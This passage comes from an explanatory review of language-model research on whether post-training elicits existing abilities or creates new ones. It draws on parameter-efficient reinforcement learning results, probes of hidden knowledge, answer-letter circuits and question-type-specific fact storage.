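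| Parameters trained | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests | Share of the full gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

The results without training and with all parameters trained also come from the other paper, so differences in testing could affect the shares. These tests have no answer options, so the gains can't come from exploiting them.

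Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. This is plausible, and their other results mostly fit it. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best score, as one would expect if they already had more ability for training to bring out. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

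The results were weaker for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which, unlike the other models, had not been instruction-tuned. Training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of its full gain, and even training 100,352 recovered only 80%. This may be because the model had more to learn, including how to present an answer. But some of the six tests are very short, so the percentages are uncertain.

Supervised training did much worse with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues argue that a written solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce them all. A reward indicates only whether the model's own solution worked. The failure of a small supervised update therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability, because the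 update may have used its few parameters to copy the style of the written solutions.

A small update also doesn't prove that the resulting behaviour existed before training. Training a few parameters can make the model combine skills it never used together before. The experiments tightly limit how much subject matter training could have added, but put a looser limit on how much the model's behaviour could change.

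### Behaviour within reach and beyond it

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines the difference by what a model can do rather than by how much information it absorbs. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can produce with limited attempts and computing power. Training counts as elicitation if it makes some of these behaviours more likely, and as capability creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

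The phrase "in practice" is needed because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small. So a base model could in theory produce a proof that it has no realistic chance of finding.

The usual form of reinforcement learning rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of a response after training is

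new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct solution by about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 1% to 99.6%. That would look like a new ability on any benchmark, yet the model could already produce every one of those solutions. If the original success rate had been one in a trillion, the same training would have left it at about one in 45 million. In practice, the training would never have come across a correct solution to reward.

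Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four cases. The model may already produce the behaviour reliably, so training only stabilises it, as with much training on format. The model may produce the behaviour rarely, so training has to find and reward the rare successes. It may be unable to get through a long series of unlikely steps without help, such as a search procedure that saves promising partial solutions. Or it may be unable to produce the behaviour at all until it gets new information.

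Supervised training and reinforcement learning can each involve both imitation and discovery, although people often describe the first as imitation and the second as discovery. What supervised training can add depends on where the examples come from. Training on examples that resemble what the model already writes is elicitation. Examples from a stronger model or a long search can teach the model something it would never have produced, as seems to have happened with the DeepSeek model in Wang and Heckel's comparison.

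Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model mostly makes existing behaviour more likely. It can produce new abilities when the model also uses tools, interacts with an environment or gets credit for useful intermediate steps. Li and Liu attribute these abilities to the whole system rather than to the reward alone. They also point out that an experiment comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on ordinary examples may really be comparing two sources of data. A fairer comparison would train the supervised model on solutions selected by the same reward.

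Their paper argues for a distinction and contains no experiments. Its main weakness is that accessible support depends on the number of attempts. A solution with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of appearing in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 500, so the same training could count as creation in a study that allows ten attempts and as elicitation in one that allows 500. Researchers have to choose the number of attempts before seeing the results.

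Multiple-choice questions are especially unsuitable for this test. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the right one at least once in 16 attempts, so it would seem able to answer nearly every question. Researchers therefore need free-response questions to find out what a base model could already do.

### What fine-tuning does to facts

According to a widely held view, models acquire their knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches them style and format. Chunting Zhou and colleagues called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. Two studies from the following year support much of it. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning failed to improve models' knowledge or skills. Training only small add-on matrices mainly taught the models how to begin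 a response and which stylistic words to use, while training all the weights made their knowledge worse.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give false answers to other questions. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts. A count of the bits absorbed in training would also classify this slow learning as teaching.

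Morris and colleagues cite 2025 studies which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training and mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has. However, Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting.

More recently, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, looking for information inside the models that doesn't show up in their answers. The main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. If the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the information is present in the model but isn't reflected in the answer.

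Probes separated true negated statements from false ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", almost perfectly in every model, including base models whose answers were poor. Post-training fixed those answers, so scores on a benchmark of such statements would have risen sharply even though the base models already contained the information.

Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes again did well, but the models answered poorly and often ranked the texts in reverse. Post-training made their answers worse, by an average of 0.34 on a standard scale of sensitivity. After a drop of that size, a judge who started at chance would rate the AI text as more AI-like than the human one in about 40% of random pairs instead of 50%. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that post-training had destroyed knowledge.

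Laubrock also swapped layers and internal states between versions of the same model to locate the change. In the two models with a saved copy from each stage of training, the worse authorship judgements came from supervised fine-tuning and depended mainly on the early layers. The repair of negated statements depended on the middle layers. Post-training can therefore change much more than the final step of writing an answer, even when it leaves most information in place.

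A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has knowledge in any useful sense. Simple counts of words and phrases also separated the human and AI texts well, so the probe may have relied on word patterns that any record of the text would contain. The result for negated statements is more relevant to benchmarks, because readers usually can't tell whether a statement is true from its wording alone.

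### Matching an answer to its letter

A model that has worked out the right answer must still connect it to a letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, traced this step in Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text, and the researchers found a small group of them that pick up the label of the correct option. These heads identified the answer partly by its place in the list of options, for example as the second item. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, place in the list explained only part of what the heads did.

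*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that a few middle layers largely determine which letter a model chooses, and later layers make that letter more probable. The study also used a task so simple that a wrong answer suggests trouble with the format rather than missing knowledge. Models that couldn't handle the format did not clearly separate the answer letters in their output.

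This is direct evidence that choosing a letter is a distinct skill with its own internal components, as the early training of the OLMo base model suggested. But Chinchilla had learned the skill without any post-training. Post-training may therefore improve this skill only a little in a strong base model, but a lot in a small or briefly trained one.

### The same fact in different question types

All these studies treat knowing a fact and being able to express it as separate. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether this is true. It followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 saved copies of the model OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. It asked about each fact in six ways, with ten wordings for each way.

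A fact counted as available in a question type once the model's average probability for the right answer, corrected for guessing, was above 0.6. A question type counted as learned once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it. The last column of the table shows how often a fact available in another type was also available in the given type as soon as it should have been.

| Question type | Training step at which the model learned it | Facts available on time |
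|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Multiple choice, picking the wrong answer | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | After the main stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

Multiple choice came later than completion, so for a while the model could complete sentences about many facts that it couldn't yet pick from a list. The order of the first four types is less certain than it looks, because the saved copies are about 14,000 steps apart and those at 70,000, 85,000 and 99,000 steps are consecutive. The delay for the negated questions is far too long to be explained by this spacing. The model learned all six types before post-training began.

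A model may need time to learn each format, so the order in which whole question types appear doesn't show that knowledge depends on the type. The last column is a better test. If the model kept one store of facts for all purposes, a fact available in one type should also be available in any other type the model had learned. Elhelo and colleagues found that the fact was unavailable in the other type in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test. The figure was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters, though it fell to 33.5% when they raised the probability threshold to 0.8.

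Facts that a model could already produce in its own words usually carried over to other task types on time more often than facts it could only select from options. Apart from true-or-false questions, facts from the selection tasks carried over on time in 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the pair of task types. This would be expected if choosing an answer requires weaker knowledge than producing it.

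Post-training seems to have reduced the general effect of question type but not its effect on particular facts. Elhelo and colleagues found that question type alone accounted for 12% of the variation in the probabilities of right answers just before post-training, but only 1% after supervised fine-tuning. The combination of fact and question type accounted for 18% before, 21% after, and 23% in the finished assistant. The comparison is rough, because the researchers left out sentence completion after post-training, and the percentages are shares of a total that may have changed. Still, it suggests that an assistant can handle all the question types about equally well on average and yet know different facts in each.

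The researchers then looked for the components behind this in four finished assistant models from the OLMo and Gemma families. For each fact and question type, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons whose removal would impair that answer and little else. In one experiment, on the official languages of countries, removing such a set lowered performance on the targeted fact and question type by 29% to 89%. Performance on the same fact in other question types, and on other facts in the same question type, fell by no more than 8%.

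Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks, but the results may also fit a single store with a separate path to each kind of answer. Blocking one path would disrupt answers to one question type and leave the others intact, and a path that develops late would make a fact available late. The search was also likely to favour such paths over anything the question types share, because it looked specifically for components that affected only one type. Laubrock's results fit the single-store explanation better, since the information about negated statements was present even when the answers didn't use it.

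Step-by-step reasoning seems to let a model use several of these stores or paths. In an experiment on the locations of landmarks, removing the components for the type of question being asked lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for a different type of question hardly affected direct answers but lowered accuracy by up to 31% when the model reasoned first. An assistant that reasons before it answers may therefore recall facts that its base model had learned but could use only to answer another type of question.

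Either explanation is a problem for the simple formula for a multiple-choice score, which assumes that a model knows a single share K of the items. If the facts a model can use depend on the question type, K has a different value for each type, and none of these values is the true measure of what the model knows. A free-response score is then not a neutral standard for judging a multiple-choice score.

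Suppose post-training raises a model's multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, from 60% to 65%, while its free-response score stays at 60%. Comparing the two formats would credit the extra five points to better use of the options, even though the model may have learned to recognise some right answers that it still can't produce, much as a person may pick out the capital of Australia from a list but be unable to name it unprompted. Showing the model only the options would help to separate the two explanations, because it could still use clues in them but couldn't recognise the capital of Australia as the answer without knowing which country the question is about.
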